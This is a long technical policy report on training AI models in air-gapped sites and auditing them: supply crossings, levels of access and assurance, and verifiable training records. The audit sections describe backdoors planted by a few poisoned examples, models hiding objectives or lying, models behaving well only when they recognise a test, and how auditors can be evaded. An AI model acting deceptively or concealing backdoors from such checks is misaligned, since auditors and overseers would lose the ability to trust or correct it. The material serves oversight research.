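Programmers in an isolated environment can't download software packages whenever they need them, so the developer keeps its own library of packages, fixed at known versions. A server that fetches packages from the internet on request can't replace this library, because it would connect the environment to the outside. The developer should test new versions, then bring them in as batches through the staging area.

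Security patches are hard to time because waiting leaves a known weakness open, while rushing may let in a bad update. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the disclosure of a weakness and its first use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018. An air gap gives some extra time to patch against remote attackers but none against a model already running inside, so a developer worried about its own models should patch an isolated cluster almost as quickly as a connected one.

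The web needs a different kind of copy, like the stored one that Kitson and Constantin describe at OpenAI. To make such a copy, the developer collects pages in advance, screens them and builds a search index. When the model searches or opens a link, a program inside the environment answers from the stored pages, and it returns an error for any page that wasn't collected. At an illustrative 20 kilobytes of text per page, a billion pages would take 20 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Images and video would add far more.

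A model cannot learn from stored pages how to place an order or recover when a website changes halfway through a task. To teach these skills, the developer has to build imitation sites that respond. Stored pages also go out of date. But the developer can remove pages that contain answers to its tests, which it cannot do on the live web.

The store also makes a run easier to repeat, because a query should return the same pages each time, while a live web search may return different pages tomorrow. The developer needs to keep the exact collection and the search software, including its settings. If the developer refreshes the store during a run, it should keep every version and note the step at which the model switched to each one.

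### Training over several sites

The largest training runs may need more power than one site can supply. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so they can train a model together in near real time. Guo and Tomlinson warn that such connections expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where an attacker may intercept the traffic.

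Thiergart and colleagues allow encrypted links between the sites of an SL5 network, but each link must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. A stricter rule applies to the enclaves that hold the weights. No network may connect two enclaves directly, and any transfer above an enclave's outbound limit must travel on encrypted disks. One of the draft's main open questions is whether a developer can train across sites under this rule.

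The main obstacle to sharing gradients by courier is how infrequently sites can exchange them, rather than capacity. If a model has a trillion weights and each value in the gradient takes 2 bytes, one full exchange is 2 terabytes. A courier who delivers that in 12 hours averages about 370 megabits a second, which is a respectable rate. But if the run takes a step every 10 seconds, sites that share their gradients at every step would need 8,640 exchanges a day, and a daily courier allows one. Between deliveries, each site would train its own copy of the model, and the copies would drift apart.

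The authors suggest, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which the sites combine their gradients once a day by physical delivery. For this stage, it might be better to have one enclave train the model and send the new weights to a second enclave by courier each day. The second would use them to attempt tasks and return only the transcripts over the network. At about 4 bytes of text per token, a link of 1 megabit a second could carry about 2.7 billion tokens a day. The training method would have to tolerate attempts by a model that was a day or more out of date.

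Pretraining is harder to divide between sites in this way, because every site would be changing the weights. The answer also depends on whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a determined state, which the authors have not decided. If they decide that the links can, they could relax the rule on disks. If not, a developer may have to choose between fitting the run into one site and giving up this level of protection.

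Couriers would at least help an auditor, because each delivery produces a dated copy of the weights or gradients, with signatures from both ends. The developer could keep some of those copies for later checks.

### The list of crossings

The table sets out the main crossings for an isolated training run.

| Crossing | Purpose | Main risk | Could an auditor use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in, including stored web pages | Gives the model material to learn from and search | Poisoned documents | Yes. Intake lists and screening records show what entered, and when |
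| Software in | Runs the training and the tests | Hidden malicious code | Yes. Exact version numbers help to rebuild the system |
| Patches in | Correct faults and known weaknesses | A bad update, or a good one that arrives too late | Yes, to see when the system changed during a run |
| Equipment in, and out after a failure | Adds capacity and replaces broken parts | Tampering before delivery, or data left on discarded parts | Partly. Serial numbers and disposal records show which machines the site had |
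| People in and out | Operate, repair and inspect the site | Theft, bribery or remembered secrets | Yes. Auditors can enter this way, and entry logs show who else did |
| Weights out | Supply the released model or another site | Loss of the whole model | Seldom. Examining them inside is usually safer |
| Metrics out | Let staff follow the loss, speed and faults | Clues to the training method | Yes, although the developer chooses what to measure |
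| Logs out | Support security monitoring and repairs | Exposure of secrets or personal data | Yes, especially if they leave continuously over a one-way link |
| Results out | Report test scores and research findings | Exposure of methods, or selective reporting | Yes, if each result identifies the checkpoint that produced it |

Equipment probably causes more work than its single row suggests. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware fails daily, and sometimes hourly, in the densest AI data centres. Each replacement brings in a component that somebody should inspect, and may leave behind a disk holding part of a checkpoint. Destroying the disk on site protects the weights but could also destroy the only copy of a log. The developer should therefore decide in advance which records it must copy before destroying a disk, so that a technician doesn't have to decide during a repair.

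For every crossing, the developer should list the person who approves it, the largest amount allowed, and the record it leaves. Any traffic or delivery missing from the list is a fault to investigate. An auditor can check the cables, disks and visitor log for crossings that the list omits.

### Models on isolated government systems

Governments already use advanced models on networks cut off from the internet. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The weights then went to the laboratory on physical media. This is practical because a finished model is a set of files that has to be delivered only once per version.

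Training a model from scratch is much harder to isolate, because data, code and repairs keep coming in for months. A government agency that wants a model trained on its secret documents can avoid most of this by starting with an openly published model. Guo and Tomlinson note that users can run such models on their own machines and train them further on their own data. The agency carries the weights in once and does not have to admit the original developer's staff. The extra training usually needs far less computation than the original run.

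An auditor of such a project has a starting point, because anyone can compare the weights the agency brought in with the public copy. The comparison cannot show whether the public model was sound, but it narrows the questions about the agency's own work to what happened after the weights arrived.

These cases are weak evidence that a leading developer could put its whole research programme behind an air gap, because they involve a finished model or a comparatively small amount of further training. A leading developer's researchers, by contrast, change the code all day and start new experiments before the old ones have finished.

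### The dispute over practicality

After the July 2026 incident, TechCrunch and Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and an OpenAI engineer objected to full isolation. The objection is that training depends on many connected tools and thousands of researchers need access, so a developer might have to post staff to its data centres. This is more serious than OpenAI's earlier objection about keeping weights online, which is a weak argument against isolating a training run. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of a model's value to come from research inside the company as AI takes over more of that work, which could weaken the earlier objection further.

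OpenAI's later decisions tested part of the objection. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then examined the remaining workloads one by one. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of workloads were still paused. Safety and alignment work was to move to the new environments first.

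By late October, however, OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models without live internet access, showing that leading models can be trained that way. Removing the dependence on connected tools was evidently expensive, but the company removed enough of it in about three months to continue. OpenAI has not disclosed the cost, so other developers cannot easily tell what the change would cost them. A related public figure is that monitoring the models took roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. An isolated cluster would still need that computing power, because isolation does not show whether a model is misbehaving inside.

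The objection that thousands of researchers could not work behind a full air gap remains untested, because OpenAI adopted offline training instead.

The SL5 design would partly address this by letting researchers use the isolated network from specially built offices instead of moving to a data centre. But those offices would need shielding, guarded entrances and many people with the highest clearance. Researchers would also lose working from home, video calls at their desks and quick downloads, and some would probably leave for a competitor that still offered them.

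Such costs are easier to bear when spread over several years. Thiergart and colleagues want a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nobody can build the offices, vet the staff and persuade chip makers to add security features in that time. A developer that thinks it may one day need an air gap should start that work now, and in the meantime could put the weights in an enclave and let most of its researchers keep working outside.

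## Working out what evidence an audit needs and what isolation removes

An auditor can use the list of crossings to see which records should exist, but which records to request depends on the question being asked. Someone checking whether a model can write malware needs to run it and could ignore most of the training logs. It therefore makes sense to settle the questions before negotiating access. The table covers five common questions.

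| Audit question | Evidence needed | Can it leave an isolated site? |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | The model itself, with its safety filters off, and the developer's own test transcripts | Transcripts and scores can. The model seldom can, so somebody has to test it inside |
| What data did the developer train it on? | The corpus, the file lists, the filtering code, and proof that this run used them | File lists can. The corpus is usually too large or too sensitive |
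| Did the developer follow the procedure it reported? | Logs, settings, checkpoints, records of decisions, and interviews with staff | Most records can, once the developer has removed its secrets. Checkpoints seldom can |
| Are the security claims true? | Inspection of rooms and cables, crossing records, and results of attempts to get in or out | Only conclusions. The details would help an attacker |
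| Did anyone train in a hidden behaviour? | The weights, the training data, and freedom to examine and retrain the model | Small samples of the model's internal activity can. The rest seldom can |

### The evidence behind each question

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one doesn't show that the model lacks it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call a missed ability a false negative, and they argue for deeper access largely because it would make such misses rarer. Reading the developer's transcripts is a useful check on its testing, but it doesn't replace running new tests.

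For training data, the main obstacle is size. A corpus of 20 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes each, is 80 terabytes and would take 20 years to send over a link of 1 megabit per second. A list of a billion documents, at 100 bytes per entry, would take about nine days. The auditor can therefore study the list outside and choose documents to read on site.

An auditor can check whether the developer followed its reported procedure mostly from written records, and most of these are small. The developer will want to remove training secrets before releasing any of them. The auditor should compare a sample of the edited records with the originals, inside the site, to check that nothing else was removed.

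Security claims are hard to audit because some of the evidence is physical and the written evidence would help a thief. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against judging a developer by the security that outsiders can see. A company may protect its public service well while leaving its training machines and stored weights exposed. They report that at least two leading developers have already had research secrets stolen.

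Hidden behaviour is the hardest thing to rule out. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, cite a 2023 study in which as few as 100 poisoned examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. If 100 such documents were hidden among a billion, an auditor who read a random million would have about a 9.5% chance of seeing any of them, and would then have to recognise what they had found. An auditor who prompts the model has to guess the trigger, and according to Charnock and colleagues, a backdoor can remain very hard to find this way even with the whole dataset. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an exercise in which a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send prompts did not.

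### Access levels

Charnock and colleagues divide access into use of the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the previous level.

| Level | Use of the model | Information from the developer | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the replies and written reasoning. Try several checkpoints and a version without safety training. Switch off the filters | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, a list of safeguards, and statements about internal tests | Obvious dangers and weaknesses |
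| AL2 | Train the model further on the auditor's own data. See the probability of each token | How the developer ran its tests | A better estimate of what the model can do, and whether its safeguards withstand targeted attacks |
| AL3 | Read and change the model's internal activity. Retrain it towards goals the auditor sets | The make-up of the datasets, and full test reports and transcripts | Probably the most accurate picture, including behaviour that prompts fail to bring out |

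An auditor would have at least 20 working days at AL1 and AL2, the period that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats as enough for most evaluations. AL3 would take longer. Outside evaluators had no more than about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The paper reports no known case, as of January 2026, of an outsider trying AL3 methods on a closed model, or of a leading developer disclosing more about its training data than AL1 requires.

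An air gap rules out none of the three levels, because an auditor can have any of them in any location. Someone at a terminal inside a sealed site could have AL3, while someone with a remote account at a connected developer has only AL1. Charnock and colleagues suggest on-site work as one way to allow deep access while keeping the weights on the developer's servers.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. These are easy to confuse with the access levels, but a high access level does not guarantee a high assurance level. For example, an auditor might examine one model in great depth and know nothing about a riskier one that the developer uses internally. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means mistaking a part of the company for the whole.

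| Level | Length and estimated cost | Main evidence | What an auditor can conclude | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Prompts to one system, some documents, and the company's own statements | The tests found no glaring problem in this system | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to bring out |
| AAL-2 | Months, about $1 million or more | Some view of the model's internals, samples of logs, and interviews | In the areas sampled, the company did what it said | Problems elsewhere, secret training runs, and sophisticated fraud |
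| AAL-3 | Years, several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, records of computing use, and continuous monitoring | The company's claims are very likely true, and it has hidden no major training run | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Checks built into the hardware, surprise inspections, and several independent teams | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

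The authors recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

For an isolated site, the biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. That is a large assumption at an isolated site, where the developer controls every screen the auditor sees. A customer or regulator who reads "independently audited" should ask whether the audit relied on that assumption.

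Isolation makes some levels harder to reach and others easier. AAL-1 normally relies on remote prompts, so with an air gap even the most basic audit requires a site visit. The continuous monitoring in AAL-3 needs either an outbound link or auditors stationed nearby. But surprise inspections and counts of computing power should be simpler when all the machines are at one guarded site and every delivery is logged, though the auditor must still rule out a second site.

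### What thin access misses

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access by simulating audits in which they already knew the right answers. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied how far into the model the probe could see, how many queries it could learn from, and how large it was. The "data" in their title means queries to the model, not training data, and "compute" means the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times.

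One audit estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large. An auditor estimating this gap loses little if the developer keeps the model closed, provided the auditor can run enough queries.

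Another audit looked for cheating in which the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had asked about. The researchers scored the probes used to detect this by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random dishonest case above a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes that saw only the final answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the numerical score behind each answer raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, the model's last internal layer added another 0.06, and its first layer added 0.05. Even with everything visible, the average was only about 0.7.

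This resembles an audit in which the auditor hands over questions at the door of a sealed site and staff bring back the answers. The comparison is loose because the test used 1,500 tiny models that gave yes-or-no answers, and the researchers chose false answers that would be hard to spot. With a language model, an auditor would usually notice a reply to the wrong question but might not notice a reply from a tamer version of the same model.

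The third audit used four openly published language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. The models were instructed to deceive, and the probes had to detect the resulting lies without access to the instruction. The table shows the average AUROC.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing inside the model | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

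Given one lie and one honest reply, a probe with limited access and few transcripts would rank them in the wrong order about 27% of the time. With access to one layer and many transcripts, it would do so 2% of the time. Extra transcripts made up for much, but not all, of the missing access. Further layers added 0.01 or less each on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The benefit also varied between models. With only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, where deeper layers kept helping. A rule that set one level of access for every model could therefore give auditors too little access to some.

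The most useful evidence in this test was also small. The researchers compressed each layer's activity to 256 numbers per reply. At 2 bytes each, one layer's numbers for 3,000 replies take up about 1.5 megabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second link can send in about 12 seconds. Limited bandwidth therefore wouldn't justify a developer's refusal to release them, but the developer could reasonably worry about what they reveal. The auditor would also have to check on site that the numbers came from the model.

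Even with deep access, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. When the models lied by changing their normal answer under pressure, the probes scored 0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model, no better than guessing. More transcripts made these results slightly worse on average, probably because the probes were fitted to the peculiarities of one kind of lie. All of these results come from benchmark transcripts, and a better method might do better with the same access. But an auditor who has seen inside a model and found no lies should say which kinds of lie the test covered.

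### What an auditor loses at an isolated site

Nobody outside a strict air gap can send the model a prompt directly. An auditor can have 10,000 prompts carried in on a disk and the replies carried out, which works for a fixed test. This works badly for a tester who wants to follow up on a strange answer, because a 20-turn conversation takes 20 days with a daily courier. Training a model offline does not prevent outsiders from sending it prompts remotely, so it is a poor reason to refuse remote access.

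Auditors also like to use their own test programs. At a sealed site these count as incoming software, so security staff scan them and may need to read them. The developer could then learn the questions in advance and train the model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer can neither watch nor influence the tests, which conflicts with the site's practice of inspecting everything that enters. A third party could do the inspection, and protected hardware may eventually keep each side's secrets from the other.

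An audit also depends on who chooses what the auditor sees. If 2% of a run's logs show a problem, an auditor who draws 150 logs at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, but if the developer picks the 150, the chance could be zero. Brundage and colleagues recommend random samples, comparisons between public and private documents, and protected channels for staff who want to report wrongdoing. All of these can work behind an air gap, provided the auditor draws the random samples and the developer cannot predict them.

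Visits tend to be short because they take up so much staff time. If four auditors each need an escort for 20 eight-hour days, the developer gives up 640 hours of its most trusted employees' time. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun tests that failed. Inside an air gap, auditors also lose time waiting for their software to clear inspection, so it would help to count the visit's length from when their tools work.

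The auditor's report and notes also have to leave the site, and someone will check them for secrets first. This check is reasonable at a site that protects weights and training methods, but an employee who can remove secrets can also remove embarrassing findings.

### Separation or secrecy

Most of these losses also occur under the terms that developers without an air gap set for auditors, so they cannot be attributed to the air gap alone. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside researchers who investigated the July 2026 incident at OpenAI's offices had six days and could not query the main model involved. More generally, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says in *Evaluation Awareness* that evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the US government's own testing centre lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

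Publication is also disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. A month before the story, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had backed "editorial independence" days later. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them would take secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

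A developer can also decline an evaluation. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing. Anthropic serves its models online, so an air gap is probably not the reason. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes government officials withholding key documents about a voluntary testing scheme, despite an earlier agreement with the non-profit group that had sued for them.

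The air gap stops auditors from prompting the model remotely, delays them in bringing in tools, and accounts for some of the cost of long visits. When an auditor who is already on site can't use the model, choose the samples or write the conclusions, it is because the developer or a government wants secrecy. Those restrictions may still be justified, because secrecy can be part of security.

The case for putting security first starts from what a thief would gain. Delaney and Acharya note that developers keep their most capable models internal for months. They put the cost of a leading training run at close to $1 billion in 2025, so stealing a finished model could be much more attractive than building one. To be at the forefront, a thief has to steal the model before release, which is also when an audit could do the most good. A stolen model that can do AI research would also help the thief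 build the next one. Charnock and colleagues, who favour wider access, accept that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. On the security-first view, the training method needs protecting as much as the model does, and an air gap does not protect it if visitors can leave knowing how it works.

The same argument also gives outsiders a reason to inspect internal models. Delaney and Acharya say outside auditors cannot see the dangers of these models, and want the US government to require more disclosure and test models earlier in development.

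Those who put access first worry that a weak audit could give false reassurance. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model able to recognise a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards, so its transcripts would look the same as a safe model's. Apollo proposes letting evaluators see inside the model. The lie-detection results partly support this, since one internal layer helped a great deal in detecting familiar lies but was much less reliable for new ones.

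Supporters of access can also point to other industries. Brundage and colleagues note that companies show their secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Some use "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions that it could bias. Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had.

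Much of this disagreement depends on how many people already know the secret. If 2,000 employees can read the training code, ten auditors with the same vetting increase the number of people who could leak it by 0.5%. If only 20 employees can read it, the increase is 50%. The security argument is therefore strong only if the developer is equally strict with its own staff, which an auditor can check by asking for the list of people with access.

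Other comparisons would help separate the two causes. If a developer imposes the same limits at its connected offices as at its sealed site, the air gap is not the reason for them. The developer could also state which crossing of the air gap each restriction protects. A developer that fears losing the weights should be willing to let an auditor use them at a guarded terminal, and if it still refuses, it has another concern. A secret about a training method loses value as rivals catch up, so a developer that will release the evidence in two years is probably protecting its lead, while one that never will may be protecting its reputation.

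Cuts to a report are harder to judge. One person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. A neutral reader with both the original and redacted versions could count the cuts. If the developer removed 5 of 50 favourable findings and 10 of 20 unfavourable ones, the difference could reflect bias, but unfavourable findings may also describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. The reader would therefore need to compare findings with similar amounts of technical detail.

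Outsiders can rarely make these comparisons, because evaluators usually work under confidential contracts. Publishing the terms of access, as the AI Evaluator Forum asks, would provide some of the missing evidence even where the law does not require access and the findings must stay private.

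## Keeping training records that an outsider can check later

An auditor who arrives after a training run has ended can examine only what the developer kept, even with full access. By then the developer has usually overwritten most checkpoints and replaced some of the machines, and nobody may remember why the team restarted the run partway through. A developer that wants to allow a later audit has to make the records during the run, in a form that shows whether anyone has changed them since.

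### What to record during the run

| Record | What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data order | The contents of every batch, in sequence, including skipped and repeated documents | The auditor can search the corpus but can't tell what the model learned from |
| Code and settings | Exact versions of all software, and the step at which each change took effect | A replay runs a different calculation |
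| Random seeds | Every seed, and the state of each random-number generator at each checkpoint | A replay goes its own way almost at once |
| Checkpoints | The weights and everything else needed to resume | Nobody can replay anything |
| Hardware use | Which machines ran which job, and when | Nobody can rule out other training on the same machines |
| Staff interventions | Restarts, rollbacks and manual changes, with names and reasons | An honest repair looks like a falsified record |

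Checkpoints are the easiest records to get wrong, because a copy of the weights looks complete. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe a system for auditing fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They warn that a replay from an incomplete checkpoint, such as one without the position in the learning-rate schedule, can diverge from the original run even when the saved weights look plausible.

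Full checkpoints are also large. If the running averages and a more precise copy of the weights bring the total to 14 bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes 14 terabytes, and 10,000 of them take 140 petabytes.

A developer that rolls back to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of training, should keep the records of the discarded training. Otherwise, an auditor will find three days of computing that are missing from the training records.

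### Commitments

A commitment is a short code that the developer computes from a file and gives to an outsider in advance. The code comes from a cryptographic hash function, which accepts a file of any size and typically produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the file produces an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. When the developer later reveals the file, the auditor computes the code again and checks whether it matches the original.

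A file's hash reveals nothing useful about a long, unpredictable file, but a rival could guess the contents of a short one. If the file contains only the learning rate, the rival can hash every plausible value until one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a random number, called a salt, to the file before hashing it and keeps the salt secret until disclosing the file.

Commitments suit an isolated site because they are small. Codes for 10,000 segments of a run take up 320 kilobytes, which a link of 1 megabit a second can send in under three seconds. The developer can reduce these to a single code with a Merkle tree, hashing the codes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one code, the root, remains. Lodging the root commits the developer to all 10,000 segments. To show later that a segment belongs to the tree, the developer supplies the 14 neighbouring codes on the path up to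 the root. The root is 64 characters long when written out, so if the site has no outbound link, someone can carry it out on paper.

The developer must lodge the codes somewhere outside its control, such as with a regulator, with the auditor or on a public ledger that nobody can edit. A code lodged in March shows that the file existed in March and has not changed since. It doesn't show that the file is accurate, because a developer can lodge a code for a false log as easily as for a true one. To check the file's accuracy, somebody has to repeat part of the computation.

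### The checking procedure

1. Before training begins, the developer lodges commitments to the corpus, the data order, the code, the settings, the seeds and the starting weights.
2. During the run, the developer divides training into segments, saves a full checkpoint at each boundary, and lodges commitments to each segment's records.
3. After the commitments have arrived outside, the auditor obtains a random number that the developer could not have predicted, and uses it to choose segments.
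4. The developer opens the records of those segments inside the boundary, and the auditor checks them against the lodged codes.
5. The auditor loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment and replays the training steps.
6. The auditor compares the resulting weights with those the developer committed to. Only the verdict and any figures agreed in advance leave the site.

The auditor must choose which segments to check after the developer has committed to its training records. A developer that knew the choice in advance could train those segments honestly and falsify the rest. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the training behind scientific papers, makes the choice with a random number from a source such as the next block of a public ledger, which does not exist until after the commitment. Someone may have to carry that number into an isolated site.

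*SciCheck* also reduces storage by drawing segments at the end of each pass through the data. The scientist keeps the chosen segments and deletes the others. For the trillion-weight model, keeping 300 starting checkpoints would take 4.2 petabytes instead of 140, plus whatever the current pass requires. However, an auditor who becomes suspicious a year later can no longer ask for a different segment. A developer could partly address this by also keeping a sparse set of checkpoints permanently.

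The comparison in the last step needs a tolerance, since rounding can make an honest replay end in a slightly different place. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a measure that divides the mismatch by the distance the weights travelled:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

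Here $W_{i-1}$ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, $W_i$ is the checkpoint the developer recorded at the end, and $\hat{W}_i$ is the checkpoint the replay produced. If the weights moved a distance of 10 during the segment and the replay ended 0.1 away from the recorded checkpoint, the error is about 1%. The auditor should set the limit on acceptable error beforehand, using segments known to have been recorded honestly, because normal error depends on the hardware, the model and the length of the segment.

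A replay can fail the test because the developer cheated, but the mismatch could also come from a faulty bit in memory or a bug in the auditor's software, as Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The check deters nobody if the developer can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and the arrangement will collapse if the auditor treats every bug as fraud. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of deeper investigations that must end in a finding of either cheating or malfunction.

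### How many segments to replay

If a run has $N$ segments, of which the developer altered $k$, and the auditor replays $s$ at random, the chance of catching at least one altered segment is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^s.$$

Suppose the developer altered 1% of 10,000 segments and the auditor replays 300 chosen at random. The chance that all 300 are unaltered is about $0.99^{300}$, or 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one altered segment. If the developer altered only one segment, the chance of catching it is 300 in 10,000, or 3%.

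| Altered segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 replays catch one | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 50 | 78% | About 580 |
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |

The calculation assumes that every altered segment fails its replay. Even then, random replay is poor at finding brief interventions, although it is good at exposing a developer that falsified much of a run. This is a serious weakness for detecting backdoors, because 100 poisoned examples could fit into a single segment.

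A low chance of detection can still deter a developer if the penalty is large enough. Under a simple model that Xia and colleagues give, cheating stops paying on average when

$$\frac{\text{penalty}}{\text{gain}} > \frac{1-P}{P}.$$

If the chance of detection is 95%, a penalty worth about 5% of the gain is enough to deter cheating, but at 3% the penalty must exceed 32 times the gain. The model assumes that somebody can enforce the penalty, which is doubtful if the gain is a commanding lead in AI.

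Replaying 300 of 10,000 equal segments takes about 3% of the original computing time, plus the time to load checkpoints. For a 100-day run, that is about three days on the same cluster, and the developer can't use the cluster for anything else during that time.

### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

The idea of checking training by replaying it goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues. They had the narrower aim of helping a model's rightful owner prove ownership against a thief, and helping a customer check training that it had paid someone else to do. The trainer keeps a series of checkpoints, the data used between them and the settings. Once per pass through the data, the verifier sorts the recorded updates by size and replays the largest. Honest updates tend to be small, and Jia and colleagues expected errors in a forged record to show up most clearly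 in the large ones.

Proof-of-learning was meant to make forging a training record take at least as much computation as training the model. But *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that forged records could pass its checks. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) also reports that different training data can sometimes produce almost the same updates, so a record that replays correctly may not identify the data that was used.

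Choi and colleagues responded with a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data. The developer must convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights, and the protocol should withstand any computationally feasible cheat, even one that takes more compute than the original training run. Their main defence is to limit the developer's choices by making it commit in advance to the seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer then cannot adjust either one later to make a false record fit.

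The starting weights need checking because an accurate record of a run can still leave out earlier training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, raises the possibility that a developer first trains on a private dataset and then presents the resulting weights as its starting point. Every later segment would still replay correctly. If a run starts from an existing model, the auditor needs either a record of that model's training or a starting point that is already public.

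Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes little computation and can cover every segment. Just after a model trains on a text, its loss on that text has dropped more than its loss on comparable text it has not seen, and this gap shrinks as training continues. In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia models of up to 1 billion weights, the gap was on average largest at the checkpoint immediately after the text appeared. If a developer says that it used certain documents between two checkpoints and the second checkpoint shows no such gap for them, the record is probably false. The whole set of checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

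This test is much better at detecting declared data that was left out of training than undeclared data that was added. A model that trained on all the declared documents and some undeclared ones would still remember the declared ones. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few places. They do not claim that their methods are provably secure.

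Reinforcement learning is a further difficulty. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol does not apply when the developer can't know all the data before training, and in reinforcement learning the model produces much of the data itself. The developer could instead commit to the tasks and grading code beforehand, and to the model's attempts as they happen. An auditor could then replay the weight updates from the recorded attempts, and separately rerun a few attempts from the checkpoint that produced them. A stored copy of the web would make the reruns easier.

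### ReplayAudit

ReplayAudit, published in November 2026, puts most of these ideas into a working system. It concerns a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether the company did the work. The experiments use LoRA, a lightweight method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. The company commits to a record of every step and saves a full checkpoint every few steps. The auditor draws the steps to check only after the company has sealed the whole record at the end.

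The draw is weighted toward unusual steps. The company's record includes the loss and the size of the update at each step. ReplayAudit ranks the steps by how unusual these figures are, gives about 80% of the checks to the most unusual 15% of steps, and spreads the rest over all the others. An odd figure doesn't count against the company, because a step passes or fails only on its replay.

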